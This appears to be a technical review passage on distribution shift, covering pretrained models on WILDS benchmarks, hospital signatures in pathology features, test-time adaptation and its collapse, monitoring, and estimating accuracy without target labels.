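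### Current scores on iWildCam and FMoW

*AutoFT* (2024), which learns the fine-tuning objective, set the previous records of 52.0 on iWildCam and 51.8% in FMoW's worst region with a larger CLIP model. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) reached 52.9 and 53.3% with FINO, a method for adapting DINOv3, an image model pretrained without labels. The original source-only baselines scored 31.0 and 32.3%. FINO's lead over *AutoFT* is small, and the two used different models and protocols.

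Most of the progress on iWildCam comes from pretraining. A small classifier trained on DINOv3's unchanged features scored 51.4, while the same architecture trained from scratch scored 10.1. Fine-tuning DINOv3 on source labels lowered the score to 43.4. On FMoW, the unchanged features gave 45.0% and ordinary fine-tuning gave 40.5%. LP-FT, which trains the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network, avoided most of that drop but, at 44.1%, still did not beat the unchanged features.

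Not every large pretrained model does this well. When Gardès and colleagues repeated the test with SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text, its unchanged features scored only 11.3 on iWildCam and 30.0% on FMoW. They used the same settings as in the DINOv3 experiments, which may have put SigLIP2 at a disadvantage. Still, the choice of pretrained model affected the iWildCam score much more than any adaptation method did.

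Better pretraining has not removed the loss on FMoW. FINO's worst-region accuracy was 72.1% on in-distribution images and 53.3% on shifted ones. The gap is about 19 points, down from 26 in 2021.

### Tumor patches: high accuracy at new hospitals

Networks trained from scratch on the tumor task still lose accuracy at new hospitals, much as they did in 2021. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a network with 96.6% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two new hospitals.

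Models pretrained on large collections of tissue slides do far better. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) took 20,000 patches from each of the five hospitals, trained linear probes on each hospital's patches and tested them on patches from each of the other four. AUROC is the probability that a random tumor patch gets a higher score than a random normal one. The average AUROC over the 20 pairs of training and test hospitals was 0.885 for CLIP and 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model.

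A model can have a perfect AUROC and still misclassify patches if its decision threshold is wrong. Koyun also gave every hospital equal numbers of tumor and normal patches, so class proportions do not shift in the test. Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS-CAM17* lists 98.3% balanced accuracy for a linear probe on UNI, another pathology model. That figure is secondhand, but it is consistent with Koyun's results.

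Pretraining cannot supply the meaning of a new label. Koyun also transferred probes between tasks where both the tissue and the definition of the positive class changed, such as from detecting tumor in lymph nodes to distinguishing types of colorectal polyp. AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. These pairs are nearly different tasks, so they are an extreme case of concept shift.

Pathology models with text encoders can classify patches without any labeled source data. On the *WILDS* tumor patches, MICS Lab's leaderboard gives a zero-shot F1 of 89.4 for KEEP, 83.2 for CONCH and 70.2 for a large general-purpose CLIP model. PLIP and QuiltNet scored lower than the CLIP model, at 51.0 and 44.3, even though they were trained on pathology images. None of these experiments measured how much accuracy the multimodal language models behind current chatbots lose under the same shifts.

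### Pathology models still encode the hospital

The features that transfer well between hospitals also reveal which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten models using patches of five cancer types from five medical centers. A linear classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the center with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. With UNI2-h's features, the accuracies were 96.0% and 75.4%.

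They also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbors in the representation and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same center. This ratio was 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1. The center also affected predictions. When a nearest-neighbor classifier using Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, the closest patches of that type came from the same center as the test patch more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if the center had no influence.

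*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* extended this work to 20 models and 34 centers with a benchmark called PathoROB. Its index compares two kinds of neighbor:

index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbors with the same class from other centers, and OS counts neighbors of other classes from the same center. An index of 1 means the center never outweighs the class. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Standardizing the stain colors and correcting the features for each center did not fully remove the loss of accuracy across centers.

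Larger networks may not solve the problem of distribution shift. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found that 12 pathology models were consistently more robust than ordinary ResNets, but that the mid-sized pathology models did as well as or better than the larger ones.

A classifier can reach an AUROC of 0.996 at new hospitals even if its features reveal the hospital, because it can ignore that information, as in the theory from Shen and colleagues. In Koyun's experiment, using the hospital's signature also could not have helped a probe during training, because each probe trained at a single hospital, where every patch has the same signature. The signature becomes a risk when a developer pools data from hospitals with different rates of disease, as in the experiment from Carretero and colleagues.

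### Removing the signature without target images

Developers can reduce the hospital's influence without any images from the target hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, which uses a public set of tissue sections prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners. Given a patch from one combination of stain and scanner, the model must find the same piece of tissue among 900 patches from another combination. All 900 candidates share the same stain and scanner, so neither helps identify the match. The number of parameters changed in training is less than 5% of the number in the original model.

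SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index for all seven models tested, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. These gains are somewhat overstated because the same index determined when to stop training. Class accuracy on PathoROB's own data changed by only −0.5 to +0.3 points. Better evidence that the new features are useful is that average performance improved for every model on two separate benchmarks, covering gene expression and slide classification. However, calibration got worse for several models.

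SPECTRA's method suggests that unlabeled target images are particularly valuable when paired with source images of the same slides. A hospital that buys a new scanner could create such pairs by rescanning some of its old slides. The pairs would show exactly what the scanner changed, which separate collections of old and new slides do not.

### What unlabeled images add to a strong model

The fairest baseline for adaptation is now a simple classifier trained on the unchanged features of a strong pretrained model. Gardès and colleagues compared several methods with this baseline, all using DINOv3. The third task in the table is to identify where a protein is in microscope images of cells from new experimental batches.

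| Method | Unlabeled images used | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst-region accuracy | Protein location, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged features | None | 51.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning on source labels | None | 43.4 | 40.5 | 52.6 |
| Group DRO | None | 26.1 | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| DANN | Target | 38.5 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| CORAL | Target | 38.5 | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| Continued pretraining | Source | 50.0 | 48.4 | 60.0 |
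| FINO | Source | 52.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

DANN and CORAL fine-tuned the whole network using unlabeled target images. On iWildCam, both scored about 13 points lower than a classifier on the unchanged features. On FMoW, they beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than 5 points, but Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, did equally well without target images. The FMoW gain is therefore weak evidence that the target images helped.

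Continued pretraining of DINOv3 on source images, without labels, added 18 points on protein location and 3 on FMoW but lowered the iWildCam score by 1.4. The gain was largest on protein location because microscope images with colored fluorescent markers look very unlike the web photos DINOv3 was trained on. The gains in *DIET-CP* were also larger on images less like web photos.

FINO adds metadata, such as the place and time of each image, to continued pretraining. The developer decides whether the features should preserve or discard each kind of metadata. Training preserves a kind by moving an image's features toward the average for images with the same value, and discards it by reversing the gradient, as in DANN. On FMoW, preserving the geographic subregion and discarding the year raised accuracy from 48.4% to 53.3%, while preserving all 13 kinds of metadata gave no gain over using none.

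The FMoW result goes against the usual reasoning behind alignment, because features that reveal the region were more useful. Buildings of the same type look different across regions, so knowing the region can help a classifier interpret an image. On iWildCam, FINO discarded the time of day, but its gain of 1.5 points over the unchanged features is less than twice the standard deviation between runs.

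Self-training can also use a strong pretrained model as the teacher. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a detector on frozen features from DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, using only source labels. This detector labels all the target images once, and a separate student then learns from those labels. A better teacher should make fewer of the early mistakes that self-training reinforces. But a developer could deploy the teacher itself, so training the student is worthwhile only if it is more accurate or needs less compute to run.

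*Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used two pretrained models to improve the adaptation of classifiers that label every pixel in an image. DINOv3 supplied reference features for each class, and SAM, which outlines objects, cleaned up the pseudo-labels. Together they improved every adaptation method tested, though methods that were already strong gained less.

These experiments leave largely untested whether strong models benefit from target images in continued pretraining. Garg and colleagues found a gain from including target images, but their networks started from random weights. A comparable test for DINOv3 would continue pretraining once on source images alone and once on source and target images together, with the same total number of images. The results for protein location suggest that target images would help most when they look unlike anything in the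 original pretraining data.

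## Adapting the model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation updates the model after deployment, using each batch of unlabeled inputs as it arrives, whereas the training methods described so far change the model only before deployment. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, give three reasons to do this: the source data may be unavailable, reprocessing them may take too much computation, and the model may be too inaccurate to use without adaptation. A hospital that buys a tumor classifier, for example, may not receive the slides used to train it.

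A developer who adapts a model before deployment can go through the target data many times and discard a bad result. Test-time adaptation usually processes each batch once, in the order the inputs arrive. If an update makes the model worse, its next predictions are worse too, and the next update is based on those predictions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls this error accumulation and distinguishes it from catastrophic forgetting, in which many updates gradually erase what the model learned from the source data.

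### Recomputing batch statistics

The simplest form of test-time adaptation involves no training. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which standardize each feature x and then rescale it:

output = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature over the current batch, and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. After deployment, the network normally uses fixed values of μ and σ estimated from the source data.

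Suppose a feature responds to sharp edges and has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on the source data. An image with a value of 6 gets a standardized value of +1. If a blurry camera halves every response, the same scene gives 3, which becomes −0.5 when standardized with the source statistics. Later layers then process the scene as if it had fewer edges than average. On the blurry images, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so recomputing the statistics restores the value to +1. This correction exactly undoes any change that shifts or scales a whole feature, but not more complicated changes.

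Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested the correction on ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to ImageNet photos at five levels of severity. The correction raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% and improved all the model families they tested.

Estimates from a few images are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues also blended the source mean μ_p with the mean μ_q of n target images:

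μ = [N/(N + n)] μ_p + [n/(N + n)] μ_q

They blended the variances in the same way. N is the number of images the source statistics count as. Adapting to a single image helped when N was 16, but when N was 0 it took about eight images just to match the unadapted model.

The benefit of recomputing batch normalization statistics depends on how the network was pretrained. On a corruption error score where lower is better, it improved a large network trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network had been pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the score only went from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got slightly worse. The method can't be applied to many vision transformers, because they use layer normalization, which standardizes each input separately and so has no batch statistics to replace.

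### Tent: making predictions more confident

Tent recomputes the batch statistics and also trains γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. It minimizes the entropy of the predictions, averaged over the batch:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions are more often correct and because corruption tends to raise entropy. They left the other parameters alone because, without source data, those parameters are the only record of what the model learned. Each batch gets one update, which takes effect from the next batch.

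In 2020, Tent set a record on ImageNet-C with an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the statistics alone. On CIFAR-10 with the most severe corruptions, recomputing the statistics lowered error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent lowered it to 14.3%, so the statistics accounted for almost nine-tenths of the improvement. DANN reached 18.3% on the same images, even though it also used the source data.

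Tent also lowered error from 18.2% to 10.0% when the source was photographed house numbers and the target was MNIST digits. With the source and target swapped, a shift on which DANN had also failed, Tent raised error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent makes predictions more confident, which mostly reinforces mistakes when most predictions are wrong.

### Zero entropy with half the answers wrong

A classifier that predicts the same class for every input with complete confidence also has zero entropy. In the example below, a batch contains two tumor patches and two normal ones. In this simplified version, adaptation adds the same number to every patch's log-odds of tumor, much as Tent's shift parameters act on every input at once.

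| | Tumor probability at first | After adding 1 to the log-odds | After adding a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor patch A | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Tumor patch B | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| Normal patch C | 70% | 86% | 100% |
| Normal patch D | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Average entropy | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The model leans toward "tumor" on three of the four patches, so shifting every prediction toward "tumor" lowers the average entropy. The shift also changes the prediction for patch D from right to wrong. A perfect classifier and one that always predicts "tumor" would both have zero entropy, so the loss doesn't favor the perfect one.

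Wang and colleagues recognized that optimizing a single prediction has a trivial solution, so they trained on whole batches with shared parameters, which makes that solution harder to reach but does not rule it out. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed this failure in a ResNet-50 adapting to images with severe noise. The updates suddenly grew, then shrank almost to zero as the network began to put every image in one class. The same network adapted without trouble when the noise was milder.

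### Small batches, ordered inputs and mixed shifts

Small batches give poor estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ. Niu and colleagues found that networks were more stable if their normalization layers treated each input separately, but these networks could still collapse.

Very small batches can also make the result depend on chance. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an entropy-based method called DeYO five times on blurred images, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. Final entropy was nearly the same in every run, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was 34.6% accurate, so choosing a run by its entropy would not have found the most accurate one.

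When inputs arrive one class at a time, normalizing each batch by its own mean can also remove the difference between classes that the classifier needs. Suppose a feature is near +1 for tumor patches and near −1 for normal ones. In a batch from the middle of a tumor, every value is near +1, so subtracting the batch mean leaves values near 0. A batch of normal patches also ends up near 0.

Video has this kind of order, because neighboring frames show the same object. *ADVMEM* (Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues, 2025) built a test from videos of more than 23,000 objects in 21 classes and added ImageNet-C corruptions. Without adaptation, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 62.4% on shuffled frames.

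| Error rate | Shuffled frames | One object after another | Objects of the same class also grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 46.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| RoTTA | 53.4 | 51.3 | 79.3 |

SHOT-IM favors predictions that are confident but spread over the classes. It was the best method on shuffled frames, but when the frames stayed in order, it and Tent did about as badly as random guessing. Alhuwaider and colleagues had tuned each method extensively, so carelessness doesn't explain these results. They attribute RoTTA's better result to distillation, which trains a model to match another model's predictions. RoTTA also keeps a memory of past inputs, balanced by predicted class, but adding the same memory to Tent and SHOT-IM left their error rates above 93%. When objects of the same class arrived together, even RoTTA had a higher error rate than the unadapted model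 did on shuffled frames.

Alhuwaider and colleagues suspected that the memory fails early on because it starts empty, so they filled it with synthetic images that the model confidently assigned to each class. With objects in random order, this lowered SHOT-IM's error from 93.4% with an empty memory to 48.9%. With objects of the same class grouped together, RoTTA's error fell only from 79.3% to 75.5%.

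Adaptation is harder when inputs with different shifts arrive together, because the model has to use one set of statistics and one update direction for all of them. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adapted a vision transformer to each ImageNet-C corruption separately and compared the resulting parameter changes. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.69, and one corruption had a similarity near zero with some of the others. They cite a strong method whose accuracy falls from 71.3% on separate corruptions to 65.9% when they are mixed.

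Mixing reduces the benefit of adaptation but doesn't always eliminate it. On the mixed images, the transformer scored 55.5% without adaptation and 63.2% with Tent. Fan and colleagues reached 67.2% by giving the network several sets of normalization parameters and learning which set to use for each image. Their method took about 2.5 times as long to run as the unadapted model, compared with 2.3 times for Tent.

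That delay can reduce accuracy if inputs keep arriving while the model updates. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) found that Tent's error rose under this condition at every learning rate tested.

### Choosing settings without labels

The learning rate and other settings for test-time adaptation must be chosen without labeled target data. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods and found that their accuracy varied greatly with these settings, and that the benefit depended heavily on the model being adapted. Even with ideal tuning, no method handled every common type of shift, and spurious correlations and label shift remained unsolved. *RLSbench* likewise found that test-time methods often did worse than source-only training when class proportions changed severely.

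In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) chose each method's settings using rules that need no target labels. Only one method stayed reliable under every rule, and it returned to the original model after every step. The only rules that worked consistently well used some labeled test examples or some of the pretraining data. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports the same problem with methods that outline structures in medical images, where entropy and similar substitutes for labels fluctuate under shift and give unstable results across medical centers.

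### Long runs and periodic resets

A model that adapts during use can collapse too slowly for short tests to detect. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, count a model as collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. They built a stream of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually changes into another, such as fog into rain. The stream is ten times as long as the usual test, which joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions end to end.

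They also tested a simple remedy they named RDumb, which adapts the model as usual but restores its original weights every 1,000 batches. The table gives a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the usual test and on the medium-difficulty version of the long test.

| Method | Usual test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
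| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA minimizes entropy on inputs that the model classifies confidently and that differ from earlier ones. It did very well on the usual test, but on the long one its accuracy fell to 1.1%, compared with 38.9% for RDumb. RDumb uses nearly the same loss as ETA, so the difference comes mostly from RDumb's resets. The resets work because the model gains accuracy quickly after each one, while the damage from bad updates builds up slowly.

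Some methods already had protection against collapse. CoTTA restores 0.1% of the weights at every step, which wasn't enough to prevent it. EATA penalizes moving far from the original weights. Of the earlier methods that train the model during use, it was the only one that didn't collapse with a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, however, EATA scored 38.5% on the long test, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%. EATA beat RDumb on two other networks, by 0.4 points or less.

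Recomputing the statistics without any training never caused a collapse in these tests. It gained less accuracy than RDumb, but it computes the statistics afresh for each batch, so errors can't accumulate. For a developer who can't monitor the model closely, that stability may matter more than the extra accuracy.

Resetting also has drawbacks. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every deployment. The paper describes its alternative as reaching accuracy comparable to RDumb's without choosing an interval, so resetting was still a competitive baseline three years later.

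Other methods reset only when they detect signs of collapse. Niu and colleagues restore the original parameters when the running average of entropy becomes extremely low, since a collapsed model is confident about every input. They also skip inputs with high entropy, which tend to cause large and unreliable updates, and look for parameters where small changes barely affect the entropy. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead measures how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes. Both signals can give false alarms, because a stream that really does contain mostly one class can look like a collapse.

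Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the normalization parameters, push the copies to differ, and average the resulting predictions. This raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points when batches contained one image, class proportions changed, or the data contained several kinds of shift. Averaging reduces the harm when one copy adapts badly, but it can't correct an error that all the copies share.

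### Monitoring the error rate

A model's confidence becomes less reliable as the model adapts, which makes it harder for an operator to tell when adaptation has stopped working. Even a collapsed model can be almost completely confident. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between confidence and accuracy tripled while Tent adapted to noisy CIFAR-10 images.

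Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm that takes these changes into account. It needs a small labeled sample from the source, 1,000 examples in their experiments, and works as follows:

1. After each update, run the new model on the source sample and choose the confidence threshold that best separates its correct predictions from its errors.
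2. Flag the target inputs whose confidence falls below the threshold.
3. Subtract from the flagged share the share of source examples that the original model classified correctly but would have flagged. The result is a lower bound on the target error rate.
4. Raise the alarm when this bound, after an allowance for sampling error, exceeds the original source error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

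Suppose the method flags 40% of target inputs, and 8% of source examples were flagged despite being classified correctly. The estimated error rate is then at least 32%. If the source error rate was 20% and the tolerance is 5 points, the method raises an alarm once there are enough inputs to rule out chance.

The bound holds if the rate of wrongly flagged inputs on the target is no higher than the rate on the source plus the rate of target errors that the threshold misses. Under that assumption, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the model runs. Schirmer and colleagues set the limit at 20%, which is fairly high when every alarm means taking the model out of use.

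In their tests, the alarm did not sound on ordinary ImageNet images or on satellite images from later years, where error rose but stayed within the tolerance. With severe noise, it sounded within 25 batches for all four adaptation methods. They also deliberately made Tent collapse with a very high learning rate, and the alarm detected that too. Confidence worked poorly for methods that adapt only the final layer, so for those methods they used the distance between an input's features and the nearest class.

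The alarm tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a late failure. If a model runs for 10,000 batches at 20% error and then gets everything wrong, the average takes another 667 batches to pass 25%, even without the allowance for sampling error. Checking the assumption also requires target labels. The same is true of estimating a fixed model's accuracy, but here the model producing the evidence is changing too.

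### Inputs from an attacker

Recomputing μ and σ for each batch makes the prediction for one patient depend on the other images in the batch, which doesn't happen with a fixed classifier. With Tent, an image can also affect the predictions for later batches. Anyone who can submit unlabeled inputs therefore has some influence over the model, even without access to its code, weights or any labels.

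Wu, Jia and colleagues showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) that an attacker can exploit this influence. They changed the model's predictions for the harmless inputs in a batch by adding a small share of malicious ones. They describe developers as facing a trade-off between usefulness and security.

In the blending formula from Schneider and colleagues, if the source statistics count as 64 images and a batch also has 64, the batch determines half of the mean. This halves an attacker's effect on the mean, but also the correction for a real shift. Keeping different users' inputs in separate batches stops one user from changing another's statistics, and resets limit how long a harmful update lasts. Skipping uncertain inputs is weaker protection, because an attacker can look for inputs that the model classifies confidently.

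Self-training and pretraining on unlabeled data carry a related risk if outsiders supply the data. But a developer who adapts a model before deployment can at least inspect the data and test the finished model, whereas a model adapted at test time is already making decisions as it changes.

### Majority votes in language models

Language models can also learn from unlabeled test questions. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, has a model answer the same question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains the model by rewarding answers that match it. The most common answer is a pseudo-label, and as in other self-training, it helps when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places this kind of training and test-time adaptation in one framework, since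 both use feedback from unlabeled test inputs to change a deployed model.

Suppose 30 of 100 answers to a math question are right, and no wrong answer appears more than 10 times. The right answer wins the vote even though the model is usually wrong, so training on the winning answer can make the model right far more often. On another question, 35 answers are right but 45 contain the same mistake, so training teaches the model that mistake.

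The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it is hard to apply to essays or open-ended advice. Its reward has the same weakness as entropy, because a model that answered "1" to every question would always match the majority vote and get the full reward. When a program can check the answers directly, for example by running code against tests, the reward no longer depends only on the model agreeing with itself.

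## Estimating accuracy and choosing a model without target labels

Adaptation sometimes lowers accuracy, and an operator without target labels can't see the drop. In the WILDS experiments, FixMatch lowered a tumor classifier's accuracy at a new hospital by 11 points, and Sagawa and colleagues could measure the drop only because they had that hospital's labels. Training loss and held-out source accuracy don't necessarily get worse when target accuracy falls.

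The lack of labels also makes it hard to choose a learning rate, the strength of an alignment penalty or the point at which to stop training. These choices only require ranking the candidate models, which is easier in principle than estimating their accuracy, because estimates that are all 10 points too high still rank the models correctly.

### Why average confidence is too high

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on m target inputs:

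(1/m) Σ max_c p_c(x)

Here p_c(x) is the predicted probability of class c. Average confidence matches accuracy if the model is calibrated on the target. Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence on the source, but the correction may not hold on the target.

Average confidence can greatly overestimate accuracy on the target, as the color model from the earlier stain example shows. If the model gives every patch 95% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on the source. On the target, its confidence is still 95%, but its accuracy is 50%.

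*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) measured this error on real data. On FMoW, calibrating on source data reduced the gap between average confidence and true accuracy from 33.5 points to 12.8. A variant called difference of confidences starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence from source to target. This removes any overconfidence that is the same in both domains, but it doesn't help with the color model, whose confidence never falls.

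### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead of averaging their confidence:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out source data.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of source inputs exceeds.
3. Estimate target accuracy as the share of target inputs above that threshold.

Suppose the model is right on eight of ten source patches. A threshold of 0.75 leaves eight of them above it:

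| | Confidence on ten patches | Average | Share above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 87% | 80% |
| Target | 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62, 0.55 | 79% | 60% |

ATC estimates a target accuracy of 60%. Average confidence gives 79%, and difference of confidences gives 80 − (87 − 79), or about 72%.

The threshold doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Some predictions above it are wrong and some below it are right, and the estimate is correct when these two groups are equally large:

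estimate − accuracy = P(above and wrong) − P(below and right)

Step 2 makes the difference zero on the source. ATC assumes that it stays near zero on the target.

To test this, Garg and colleagues applied each trained model, kept fixed, to many shifted datasets and averaged the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy. All the results below were computed after calibration on source data, and ATC uses entropy to measure confidence. The "disagreement" method estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs on which two separately trained copies of the model disagree.

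| Average error in points | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| FMoW | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Entity-30, new subgroups | 26.3 | 25.4 | 23.2 | 10.6 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

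ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its errors on new subgroups were too large to base a deployment decision on. The rows for new subgroups also include corrupted and newly collected images. A network can be confident but wrong about an unfamiliar subgroup, for example when it classifies a new breed of dog as a cat.

Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC estimates accuracy exactly in a simple setting with one useful and one spurious feature, provided that only the spurious feature's link to the label changes. Even in this setting, ATC overestimates accuracy if the clearest examples of each class disappear from the target.

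Imbalanced classes cause a further error, because networks tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a separate threshold for each predicted class. Across 197 shifts in imbalanced versions of CIFAR and in skin lesion images, this lowered ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. Fitting each class separately also helped other estimators, but errors remained large under an extreme label shift. When the target contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, the average error fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

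### Agreement-on-the-line

ATC looks at one model at a time. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, instead use how often several models agree. On many shifts, source and target accuracy follow a straight line on the probit scale, but fitting that line takes target labels. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The method works as follows:

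1. Train several networks on the source data.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two predict the same class on held-out source inputs, and how often they do on target inputs.
3. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line, Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they are scattered, don't trust the estimate.
5. Put each network's source accuracy into the same formula to estimate its target accuracy.

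On FMoW, the agreement line had slope a = 0.954 and intercept b = −0.121. For a network with 60% source accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253, so the line gives 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 ≈ 0.12, which corresponds to 55% target accuracy. The line through the true accuracies gives 53%.

A refinement also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the target. Let s and t be a network's source and target accuracy on the probit scale, and let A_p and A_q be the source and target agreement of networks 1 and 2 on the same scale. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then

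(t₁ + t₂)/2 = A_q + a[(s₁ + s₂)/2 − A_p]

Each pair of networks gives one such equation. With at least three networks, least squares gives an estimate of every t.

Baek and colleagues tested the refined method on collections of at least 150 models for most shifts:

| Dataset | R² of agreement line | Error, agreement line | Error, ATC | Error, average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
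| FMoW | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Tumor patches | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

The method was slightly better than ATC on the first two datasets, but ATC was better on a newer test set for ImageNet (1.1 points against 2.1). R² was low on tumor patches and iWildCam, which correctly indicated that the estimates would be worse there. Checking R² also helps with choosing a model. If agreement follows a line, accuracy probably does too, so the model with the highest source accuracy is a sensible choice.

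Developers can use checkpoints saved during a single training run instead of training dozens of networks. Accuracy estimates made this way were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on the newer ImageNet test set. But the method needs neural networks, because for random forests, linear models and other types of classifier, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line. Nobody has fully explained why neural networks are different.

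### No estimator works for every shift

Suppose a new hospital's patches look exactly like those from the old hospitals, but its pathologists count isolated cancer cells as tumor and the old hospitals did not. The classifier was right on 93% of patches under the old rule. The new rule changes the label of 10% of patches, all of which the classifier had right, so its accuracy falls to 83%. The inputs haven't changed, so the classifier's confidence doesn't change either, and every estimator described above still gives about 93%.

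Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this objection. Without restrictions on the classifier, source data and unlabeled target inputs determine accuracy only if they also determine the target labels' probabilities, q(y|x). An estimator that worked for every classifier could reveal the label of any group of inputs by comparing two classifiers that differ only on that group. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier. More unlabeled inputs don't help, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also finds for prediction sets.

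Assuming label shift rather than covariate shift can change the estimated accuracy. The earlier classifier, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, was trained on balanced classes and labels 27% of a new hospital's patches "tumor". Under label shift, its accuracy is 81%. Under covariate shift, if the prediction captures everything relevant in the input, each prediction is as likely to be right as before. The probability is 82% for "tumor" and 89% for "normal", so accuracy is 0.27 × 0.82 + 0.73 × 0.89 = 87%.

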